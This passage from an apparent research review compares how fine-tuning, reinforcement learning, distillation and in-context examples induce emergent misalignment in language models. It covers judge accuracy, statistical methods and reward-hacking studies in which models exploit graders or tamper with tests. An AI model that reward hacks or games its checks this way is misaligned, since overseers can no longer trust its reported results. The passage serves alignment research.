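The correction can fail badly when the answers come from a different kind of prompt. Liu and colleagues had another person grade 80 answers from their later experiments. The grader agreed with the judge on all 14 answers it had flagged as misaligned and found 20 more that it had missed. When Gemini's conversation history or a tool's output contained harmful answers and Gemini was asked to continue in the same way, the grader labelled all 11 sampled answers misaligned, while the judge labelled only 2. Correcting the judge's 18% with the earlier error rates raises it only to 20%. The sample deliberately included some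 borderline cases and had a single grader, so it probably exaggerates the judge's usual error. But it shows that a judge can be accurate on one set of prompts and inaccurate on another, even when the model and the rubric stay the same.

If the judge's sensitivity differs between routes, they could appear to differ in misalignment even when they don't. Suppose 30% of answers are misaligned on both routes, and the judge has a specificity of 0.989 on each. If its sensitivity is 0.85 on one route and 0.40 on the other, it will label about 26% of answers misaligned on the first route and 13% on the second. Sensitivity could differ this way if fine-tuning produced openly malicious answers while reinforcement learning produced dry, plausible, dangerous ones.

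Researchers comparing routes should check the judge's accuracy on each route separately, using graders who don't know which route produced an answer. A random sample may contain few misaligned answers, so they should add extra answers that the judge flagged or nearly flagged, then weight the results to account for the oversampling. If the judge's error rates differ between routes, they should correct each route's results separately.

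### Coarse scores and log-probability margins

A judge scoring answers from 0 to 100 may use only a few of the numbers. Nadaf examined 2,100 scored answers from models trained on harmful data and found ten distinct alignment scores, all multiples of five. More than four-fifths of the answers scored either 20 or 30. Since an answer counts as misaligned below 30, the misalignment rate depended largely on which of these two scores the judge gave. A slight change in the judge's wording or version could move many answers across this threshold. For comparisons within one experiment, Nadaf therefore preferred the average alignment score, which changes less abruptly.

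Some evaluations get smoother scores by averaging the numbers the judge might give, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. This works only if the judge writes each number as a single token. Nadaf's judge wrote numbers one digit at a time, so this method would have read a coherence score of 85 as 8 and rejected every answer as incoherent.

Nadaf's main measure avoids scoring new answers altogether. It compares the log-probabilities of misaligned and aligned answers over a fixed set of pairs:

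margin = average log p(misaligned answer | question) − average log p(aligned answer | question)

The margin rises as the model comes to favor the misaligned answers, and it needs no coherence filter.

Nadaf built the pairs by sampling 32 answers per question from each of three models, fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice. A judge scored the answers, and Nadaf paired those whose lengths differed by at most 96 tokens. Stricter length limits had removed the most clearly misaligned answers, which tended to be long. The final set has 195 pairs for 75 questions. The method still uses a judge, but the judge grades the reference answers once rather than every model's output.

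Like KL divergence, the margin works for all three routes in principle. In practice there are several obstacles:

- **Access.** The need for token probabilities excludes many commercial models, and with them much of the existing evidence on in-context examples and reinforcement learning.
- **Reasoning.** A model like o3-mini reasons before it answers, and the probability of an answer depends on that reasoning. Researchers would have to average over many samples of it.
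- **Wording.** All of the reference answers came from fine-tuned models. Another route might make a model equally malicious in a different style, and the margin would then understate its misalignment.
- **Relation to behavior.** The log-probability of the misaligned answers rose by nearly the same amount in the three fine-tuned models, between 117.9 and 119.9 nats. But in a short test, their rates of misaligned answers were 6.7%, 17.5% and 29.2%.

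The margin can therefore be used across all three routes only to supplement judged answers, and only with open models. The reference answers should come from all three routes in equal numbers, with results reported separately for each source. If fine-tuning has the largest margin only on answers from fine-tuned models, the likely reason is shared style. Each route also needs a harmless control, because training on harmless data raised the probability of misaligned answers almost as much as training on harmful data.

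Researchers should also use the full margin between the misaligned and aligned answers rather than the misaligned answer's probability alone. If short in-context examples make a model expect short answers, they will lower the probability of both long answers in a pair. Subtracting one answer's value from the other's removes much of this effect.

### Why 400 answers are not 400 observations

Suppose researchers ask a model eight questions 50 times each, and 20% of the 400 answers are misaligned. If the answers were independent, the standard error would be √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400), or 2 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would be about 16% to 24%.

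But answers to the same question tend to be alike. A question about ruling the world may draw many misaligned answers, while one about a dinner party draws almost none. If ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same question, the 400 answers carry about as much information as

400 / (1 + (50 − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. The margins of error in the table are approximate, especially in the last rows.

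| Correlation ρ | Equivalent number of independent answers | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | ±4 points |
| 0.05 | 116 | ±7 points |
| 0.2 | 37 | ±13 points |
| 0.5 | 16 | ±20 points |
| 1 | 8 | ±28 points |

High correlations (ρ) between answers to the same question are realistic. If one of eight questions draws misaligned answers 80% of the time, two do so 40% of the time and the other five never do, the average is 20% and ρ is 0.5. Nadaf saw a similar pattern in 5,200 answers to the original eight questions. Three questions never drew a misaligned answer from any model, and one question accounted for most of each model's misaligned answers.

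The correlation matters only for conclusions about other questions like these eight.

In Schreiber and Goldstein's results for GPT-4o, the gap in alignment between the insecure-code and secure-code versions varied widely by question. It was 32.1 points when they asked the model for its wish and 2.1 points when a user complained about her husband. The gaps for the eight questions average about 13 points, with a 95% interval from 3 to 23 if we treat the questions as a sample from a larger set.

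Treating answers to the same question as independent can make an uncertain difference look clear. Nadaf's rates of 41.0% after training on two harmful domains and 26.9% after training on four each came from 670 answers. If the answers were independent, the intervals would be about 37 to 45% and 24 to 30%. But the answers came from only 52 distinct questions, and intervals based on that number are 28.7 to 54.6% and 16.7 to 40.2%, which overlap a great deal.

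When researchers compare routes on the same questions, they can calculate the difference for each question and average the differences, so a question that draws bad answers from every model doesn't add much noise. Closely related questions should still count together. When Liu and colleagues grouped their 35 strictly unrelated questions into 16 families and gave each family equal weight, the gap between presenting harmful answers as behavior and as documents remained about 27 to 28 points in both domains.

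Two training runs with the same data and settings can produce different models because of the random seed, and asking one model more questions cannot reveal this variation. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the alignment gap for Llama-3.1-70B was 0.99 points out of 10 with one seed and 2.06 with the other. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the insecure-code version scored 0.33 points worse than the secure one with the first seed and 0.37 points better with the second. The second result was statistically significant (p = 0.038), although it was the opposite of the expected effect. With 23 comparisons, one such result could be chance. But a test that treats the completions as the sample supports conclusions only about those particular trained models, not about what the training usually does.

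For one route, the variance of the measured rate is roughly

V_run / R + V_question / Q + V_answer / (R × Q × n)

where R is the number of runs, Q the number of questions and n the number of answers per question in each run. Sampling more answers reduces only the last term. Once that term is small, a study gains more from extra runs and questions.

Jose and Stastny reduced each run to one score and compared four runs with five. A permutation test counts how many ways of dividing the nine scores into groups of four and five would give a difference at least as large as the real one. There are 126 ways to divide them, so their p-value of 0.008 (1/126) was the lowest possible. With three runs per route, there are only 20 ways, so a two-sided test can't go below 0.10 or reach the usual 0.05 level, however large the difference is.

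The in-context route has no training runs, but its results vary with the choice of examples, much as fine-tuning results vary between runs. Researchers should therefore compare several independently chosen sets of examples with several training runs that each use different harmful examples. If every fine-tuning run uses the same dataset, the results will vary only with the random seed, while the in-context results will also vary with the content of the examples.

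## Experiments that hold part of the comparison fixed

No published study appears to have tested supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and in-context examples with the same starting model and evaluation. Wang and colleagues come closest, but they covered only two of the methods and used a different starting model for each. Other researchers have kept the starting model and test questions the same and changed a smaller part of the training, such as who writes the answers or how detailed the feedback is. Their experiments can't rank the three methods, but they help show which features of a method affect misalignment.

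### Learning from a misaligned teacher

Askin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on bad answers for one combination of topic and task, such as medical advice, and used it as a teacher. The student was a fresh copy of the same starting model. It learned from the teacher on 240 harmless prompts about a wide range of subjects, in one of three ways:

- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The teacher answers each prompt five times, and the student trains on the answers.
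- **Full-distribution matching.** The student trains on the same answers, but at each position it learns the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token.
- **On-policy distillation.** The student writes the answers, and the teacher supplies the probability it would have given to each token the student chose.

For the first two methods, a judge model removed teacher answers with low scores for alignment or coherence, so the remaining text looked harmless. A student can still pick up misalignment from such text, an effect researchers call subliminal learning.

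Askin and colleagues used the same prompts, batch size, and number of steps and passes for all three methods. They tried six learning rates for each and reported the best run. The table gives average misalignment over teachers trained on all 12 combinations of topic and task.

| Starting model | Teacher | Supervised fine-tuning | On-policy distillation | Full-distribution matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
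| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.1% | 29.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8% | 27.1% | 38.9% | 39.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 46.5% | 26.3% | 36.5% | 36.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning passed on the least misalignment in all three models, by about 10 to 13 points. The other two methods passed on nearly equal amounts. So on-policy training does not in general protect a model from misalignment, even though it often changes a model less than off-policy training.

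In on-policy distillation, unlike in supervised fine-tuning, the student writes the text and gets more informative feedback. Full-distribution matching uses the teacher's answers and changes only the feedback, but it raises misalignment by about as much as on-policy distillation does. The increase under on-policy distillation therefore does not show that on-policy training makes misalignment worse.

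In another experiment, Askin and colleagues changed only which model wrote the answers. They kept the full-distribution feedback but had the student write all the answers once, before training. This produced misalignment comparable to that from teacher-written answers. The richer feedback is therefore the more likely reason that on-policy distillation transferred more misalignment than supervised fine-tuning.

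Another experiment in Qwen3-14B varied which model gave the student feedback and which wrote the answers. The student's misalignment depended far more on the model that gave the feedback. When that model was a teacher trained on bad medical tutoring, misalignment on four test combinations was 52.8% with answers written by the same teacher and 51.7% with answers written by a model trained on bad sports summaries. When the sports model gave the feedback instead, the rates were 12.8% and 16.4%.

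### More data, less misalignment

In another set of experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Askin and colleagues replaced the general prompts with 7,500 mathematics problems. They used a learning rate of 0.0001 for every method, rather than tuning it separately as in the first set. The four teachers had learned to give bad advice or bad critiques about medicine or sports, and the tests covered the same four combinations. The misalignment rate was 6.7% for the starting model and averaged 83.3% for the teachers.

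| Method | General prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Full-distribution matching | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The rates for general prompts are much higher than in the first table, probably because these tests leave out summarization, which produces little misalignment. The 29.8% and 57.6% figures for supervised fine-tuning of the same model therefore don't contradict each other.

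The mathematics runs had a larger dose than the general-prompt runs by every simple count, with 6.25 times as many samples, 2.08 times as many gradient steps and longer answers. But their misalignment was 32 to 43 points lower, a much bigger difference than any between the methods.

On-policy distillation also lost its lead over supervised fine-tuning, so its advantage depends on the training prompts. Askin and colleagues suggest that mathematics answers give the teacher fewer opportunities to express its misalignment. A misaligned model and an aligned one usually agree on the next step of an algebra problem, and the student can't learn misalignment from the steps where they agree.

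Training on mathematics still transferred some misalignment. With full-distribution feedback on 2,000 problems, students reached misalignment rates of 28.0% when the teacher wrote the solutions and 21.8% when the dataset's reference solutions were used, compared with 6.7% for the starting model.

### Why on-policy distillation isn't learning from a reward

In on-policy distillation, the feedback on token i of the student's answer is

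log p_teacher(token i) − log p_student(token i)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 20% and the student gives it 5%, the feedback is ln 4 ≈ +1.39, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are reversed, the feedback is −1.39. The sum of the feedback over all tokens in the answer plays the same role in the gradient as a reward does in reinforcement learning, so the two procedures are mathematically similar.

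The teacher and the grader give different feedback. For a 200-token answer, the teacher gives 200 separate numbers, while a grader usually gives one score. The teacher is also a misaligned model, and its probabilities reflect that misalignment even on harmless subjects. A grader that rewards wrong medical advice evaluates only the advice, so if the student becomes malicious in other conversations, it must have generalized from the advice on its own.

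A filtering experiment shows how much this matters. Askin and colleagues removed the student's misaligned answers before each update, keeping 80 to 85% of all answers. The final misalignment rates hardly changed:

| Starting model | Filtered | Unfiltered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 39.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen | 37.6% | 36.8% |
| OLMo | 33.8% | 34.4% |

Students can therefore become misaligned without producing openly bad answers during distillation. If a grader rewarded only bad answers, the same filter would remove every answer that could earn the reward. So the distillation results can't show whether safety training protects a model by making bad answers too rare to reinforce.

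The two procedures also stop changing the model at different points. A student receives feedback until its probabilities match the teacher's, while training with a yes-or-no reward stops changing the model once all of its answers succeed.

### A model's own answers or another model's

Dubiński and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning and varied which model wrote the training answers. They asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. They then fine-tuned each model on its own answers and, separately, on the other model's answers to the same 6,000 questions.

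During training, a system prompt described a model that answers trivia incorrectly but is otherwise truthful and helpful. This is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt presents bad behavior as acceptable so that the model is less likely to generalize it.

When the same system prompt preceded the usual eight questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 11.7% of the time after training on its own answers, compared with 21.8% after training on Qwen's. On-policy training seems to reduce misalignment here, but each figure comes from a single training run, so the random seed could account for some of the difference.

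Qwen3-32B showed no such benefit. Its rates were nearly the same with its own answers (12.0%) and GPT-4.1's (12.1%). In a version with a longer system prompt, the rates were 15.1% and 16.1%. In that version, however, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was much lower with its own answers (2.1%) than with Qwen's (18.4%).

#### What a model can learn from its own answers

Training on its own answers should barely change a model if the prompt stays the same. If the model gives answer y with probability p(y), the average gradient is

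Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to one. To give the models something to learn, Dubiński and colleagues rejected every answer containing a word that began with "a". They also tried a stricter filter on Qwen, which rejected answers that contained the word "was" or had fewer than 12 words.

If a fraction s of a model's answers passes a filter, a model that fully learns the filter ends up with a reverse KL divergence of about −ln s nats from its starting point. The two filters therefore give Qwen quite different doses of on-policy training.

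| Filter | Qwen's answers that pass | Distance to learn | Misaligned after own answers | Misaligned after GPT-4.1's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No word starting with "a" | 22% | 1.5 nats | 12.0% | 12.1% |
| No "was", at least 12 words | 45% | 0.8 nats | 2.3% | 11.5% |

Dubiński and colleagues attribute the gap in the second row to the stricter filter, under which GPT-4.1's answers were further from Qwen's usual ones. But misalignment after training on GPT-4.1's answers hardly changed between the two rows. Nearly all of the gap comes from the lower rate after Qwen trained on its own answers, perhaps because the second filter removed fewer of those answers and so left Qwen less to learn. The second dataset was also smaller, at 4,400 questions. In any case, "on-policy" training data can vary in how far they are from what the model would normally write.

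In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues varied that distance by degrees. Five models answered 5,062 trivia questions, and the researchers ranked the five answers to each question by how likely the starting model was to write them. They then trained on one rank at a time. When they used the inoculation prompt in both training and testing, DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment rose from 0.2% with the most likely answers to 8.7% at the fourth rank, then fell to 7.4% at the fifth. Qwen's rose from 2.7% with the most likely answers to 15.8% at the fourth rank.

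Without the inoculation prompt in training, DeepSeek's rate was between 17.9% and 24.9% at every rank and trended slightly downward. So training on likely answers helped when the training prompt already explained the bad behavior, but not when the model had to learn to misbehave without being asked.

#### Without an inoculation prompt

The closest match to the usual emergent-misalignment experiment is to train on harmful data with no excuse in the prompt, then test on the question alone. These figures are averages over three training runs.

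| Model and training data | Own answers | Another model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, insecure code | 28.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code, repeated | 26.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-4.1, bad security advice | 76.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, bad security advice | 46.4% | 51.4% |

On-policy training halves misalignment in the first row and raises it by about 20 points in the third. That increase depends on the test questions. When they imitated a security class, the third row's two rates were nearly equal, at 65.9% and 67.8%.

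The two insecure-code experiments show how uncertain the effect sizes are. Both used the original Claude-written code for the off-policy runs, with about 4,500 coding tasks in the first and 5,900 in the repeat, but their off-policy rates differed by 22 points. That difference is comparable to the apparent effect of switching to the model's own answers.

GPT-4.1 may also write more harmful security advice than Qwen, which could explain the third row. Dubiński and colleagues checked that every answer was bad, but a yes-or-no check doesn't show whether the answers were equally harmful. It would help to grade the training answers for severity and match the two datasets on it.

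The term "on-policy" is also only partly accurate for the insecure code. GPT-4.1 wrote its vulnerable code in response to requests for teaching examples. In the runs above, Dubiński and colleagues removed the teaching explanation from the training prompts, so GPT-4.1 had to learn to give the same code to users who hadn't asked for it. When they left the explanation in, training GPT-4.1 on its own code produced no misalignment, even on test questions that imitated the class setting, while training it on Claude's code produced 8.0%. This fits the calculation above, because training on its own code taught GPT-4.1 to do roughly what it already did under the same prompt.

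None of these experiments uses reinforcement learning, as Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge. The models wrote their answers before training began, and no reward favored one acceptable answer over another. In reinforcement learning, a model keeps writing new answers as it changes, so it can gradually move toward behavior it would almost never have produced at the start.

### Reward hacking by demonstration and by reward

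Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the way a task is graded. Two studies from 2025 report emergent misalignment in models that had learned to reward hack. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Mia Taylor and colleagues taught reward hacking through demonstrations, while Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught it through rewards. At first sight, the two studies seem to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

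However, the tasks are very different. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) describes the *School of Reward Hacks* tasks as requests for a single answer, with a prompt that reveals how to exploit the grading. For example, the model might have to write a thank-you note scored by counting phrases like "grateful". MacDiarmid and colleagues used coding environments from Anthropic's production training. Adding "grateful" ten times follows the stated rule in a silly way, while tampering with a program's tests looks more like sabotage, so a model may learn different things about its own character from each.

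Khursheed and colleagues also have evidence that one kind of hacking can increase without a similar increase in the other. They used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, in coding environments that it could exploit. They then gave it coding problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that it could pass only by cheating. Its cheating rate on one set of these problems rose from 3% to 38%, but its hacking on the *School of Reward Hacks* tasks rose only slightly. The model already hacked those tasks often before training, which left less room for an increase.

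They repeated this with models they had first trained to follow written rules, including one against gaming evaluations. These models also learned to cheat on the coding problems, but they hacked the *School of Reward Hacks* tasks less often than gpt-oss-20b did. A single measure of "reward hacking" would therefore not be enough to match training on demonstrations with training on rewards.

The two 2025 studies differ in several other ways:

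- They started from different models, and MacDiarmid and colleagues used one of Anthropic's own.
- MacDiarmid and colleagues also trained their model on synthetic documents, which can change its beliefs about cheating before any reward does.
- Their model reasoned before answering throughout training and testing.
- Their tests included situations in which the model worked as an agent, as well as ordinary conversation.

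Including reasoning in the training data could affect misalignment a lot. When Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on Qwen's wrong trivia answers, 6.3% of its answers under the training prompt were misaligned. Adding Qwen's written reasoning to the same data lowered this to 3.1%. Training on reasoning didn't help Qwen3-32B, whose rate was 17.0%. A difference between fine-tuning on demonstrations without reasoning and reinforcement learning with reasoning might therefore come from the reasoning, and its size could depend on the model.

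Results also vary within reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* contrasts the strong, consistent misalignment found by MacDiarmid and colleagues with a reproduction by the UK AI Security Institute, which used four open models and programming-contest problems. The models consistently learned to hack, but only some runs showed broader misalignment. If the results of two reinforcement learning studies of similar hacks can differ this much, a difference between one supervised fine-tuning study and one reinforcement learning study is weak evidence about the effect of the training method.

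MacDiarmid and colleagues ran a more useful comparison within their own project. According to Dubiński and colleagues, telling the model during reinforcement learning that hacking was acceptable cut misalignment by 75 to 90%. MacDiarmid and colleagues also added a similar permission to the prompts of existing episodes and fine-tuned on the result, but this did not prevent misalignment, especially on tests with agents.

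The comparison holds the kind of task fixed but changes both the training method and when the permission to hack appeared. In reinforcement learning, the model saw the permission while choosing what to do. For fine-tuning, the permission was added after the model had written its answers, so the new prompt didn't match the conditions in which it wrote them. To separate the two effects, researchers could collect hacks from a model that had the permission from the start, then fine-tune a fresh copy on those episodes with the prompt unchanged.

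Wang and colleagues trained two models to cheat, one by demonstration and the other by reward, and both scored 0% for broad misalignment on the same test questions. These are the only reward-hacking results here with shared test questions. They are evidence that neither method always turns cheating into broad misalignment, but they can't show which method would spread misalignment further when it does spread.

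### Fine-tuning and in-context learning on ordinary tasks

Researchers had a similar argument about in-context learning years before emergent misalignment. Several studies concluded that in-context learning generalized better than fine-tuning to unfamiliar data, but some of them compared GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, with fine-tuned models about 500 times smaller.

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, repeated the comparison using the same models and number of examples for both methods. They used seven OPT models, ranging from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. The tasks were to decide whether one sentence implied another or whether two sentences meant the same thing. Their main experiments used 16 examples, with ten different sets for each model. For the out-of-domain test, they chose sentence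 pairs on which a shortcut, such as counting shared words, gives the wrong answer.

Their results on one dataset show how much model size can distort the comparison. These figures use the fine-tuning checkpoint with the best in-domain accuracy.

| Model learning in context | Fine-tuned model | Better out-of-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | 125 million parameters | In-context learning, by 11 points |
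| 6.7 billion parameters | 6.7 billion parameters | Fine-tuning, by 12 points |
| 30 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters | In-context learning, by 2 points |

When the models are the same size, fine-tuning generalizes better than in-context learning in one case and about equally well in the other. In-context learning appears to generalize much better in the first row, but the models there differ in size. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the two methods generalize similarly, though results vary widely with the set of examples and the wording of the prompt.

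The paper also states that fine-tuning did better in the 30-billion-parameter model. This seems to depend on the choice of checkpoint, because some of the results use the one with the best out-of-domain accuracy. This favors fine-tuning, which produces many checkpoints to pick from. Emergent-misalignment studies face the same problem if they report the most misaligned checkpoint.

The doses also differed, even though both methods used the same 16 examples. Fine-tuning made 40 passes over them, while the prompt contained each one once.

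#### A test with artificial languages

Ghosh and colleagues argue that a fair comparison needs a precisely defined task, equal resources and a score that means the same thing for both methods. They think Mosbach and colleagues only partly met the first two conditions and failed the third. Ghosh and colleagues used artificial languages in which a grammar generates every string, so they could say exactly which strings were valid and make sure no model had seen them before.

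They tested whether a model had learned a language as follows:

1. Generate valid strings that were not among the examples.
2. Change one token in each string so that it breaks the grammar.
3. Measure how probable the model finds the valid and invalid strings.
4. Calculate how well those probabilities separate the two kinds, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The invalid strings are necessary because examples can make them more probable too. A model that has learned only which tokens are common will assign higher probabilities to both valid and invalid strings. Measuring only the valid strings would make such a model seem to have learned the grammar.

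The criticism of Mosbach and colleagues on this point seems too strong. They counted a prediction as correct if the model gave the right label a higher probability than the wrong one. This measure already compares two labels within the same model and prompt, so it avoids the main problem with raw probabilities.

Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning in most of the 18 models on new strings from the language in the examples. With enough examples, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. In-context learning came close in only a few models. With up to 32 examples, its average scores ranged from 0.59 for the Llama-3 family to 0.78 for Qwen. The two methods tied on languages with changed grammar rules, and both handled only the language closest to the original.

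The methods therefore differed more in how well the model learned the original language than in how far that learning spread. If misalignment followed the same pattern, fine-tuning could cause much more misbehavior in domain than in-context examples do, but a similar amount out of domain. The effect of in-context examples would then look broader relative to its in-domain size, even though they caused no more misbehavior out of domain.

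Ghosh and colleagues also measured whether the same strings were easy or hard under both methods. The probabilities the models assigned to individual strings under the two methods were positively correlated, but the correlation tended to weaken as the number of examples increased. Two methods can therefore appear similar at a low dose but differ at a higher one.

The kind of data also matters. When Ghosh and colleagues tried one of Mosbach and colleagues' natural-language datasets, fine-tuning generalized better out of domain, as in the earlier study. They suspect the models had already seen some of that dataset, and note that the boundary between in-domain and out-of-domain questions is less clear in natural language.

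These experiments give good reason to doubt that either method inherently generalizes more broadly, but they don't test the effect of safety training, which matters for misalignment. Ghosh and colleagues used meaningless strings and models without instruction training, so the models had no trained tendency to reject the examples. A safety-trained model may refuse to copy harmful answers in its prompt, while fine-tuning can weaken the refusals themselves. The two methods could therefore cause different amounts of misalignment even if they generalize equally well on ordinary tasks.
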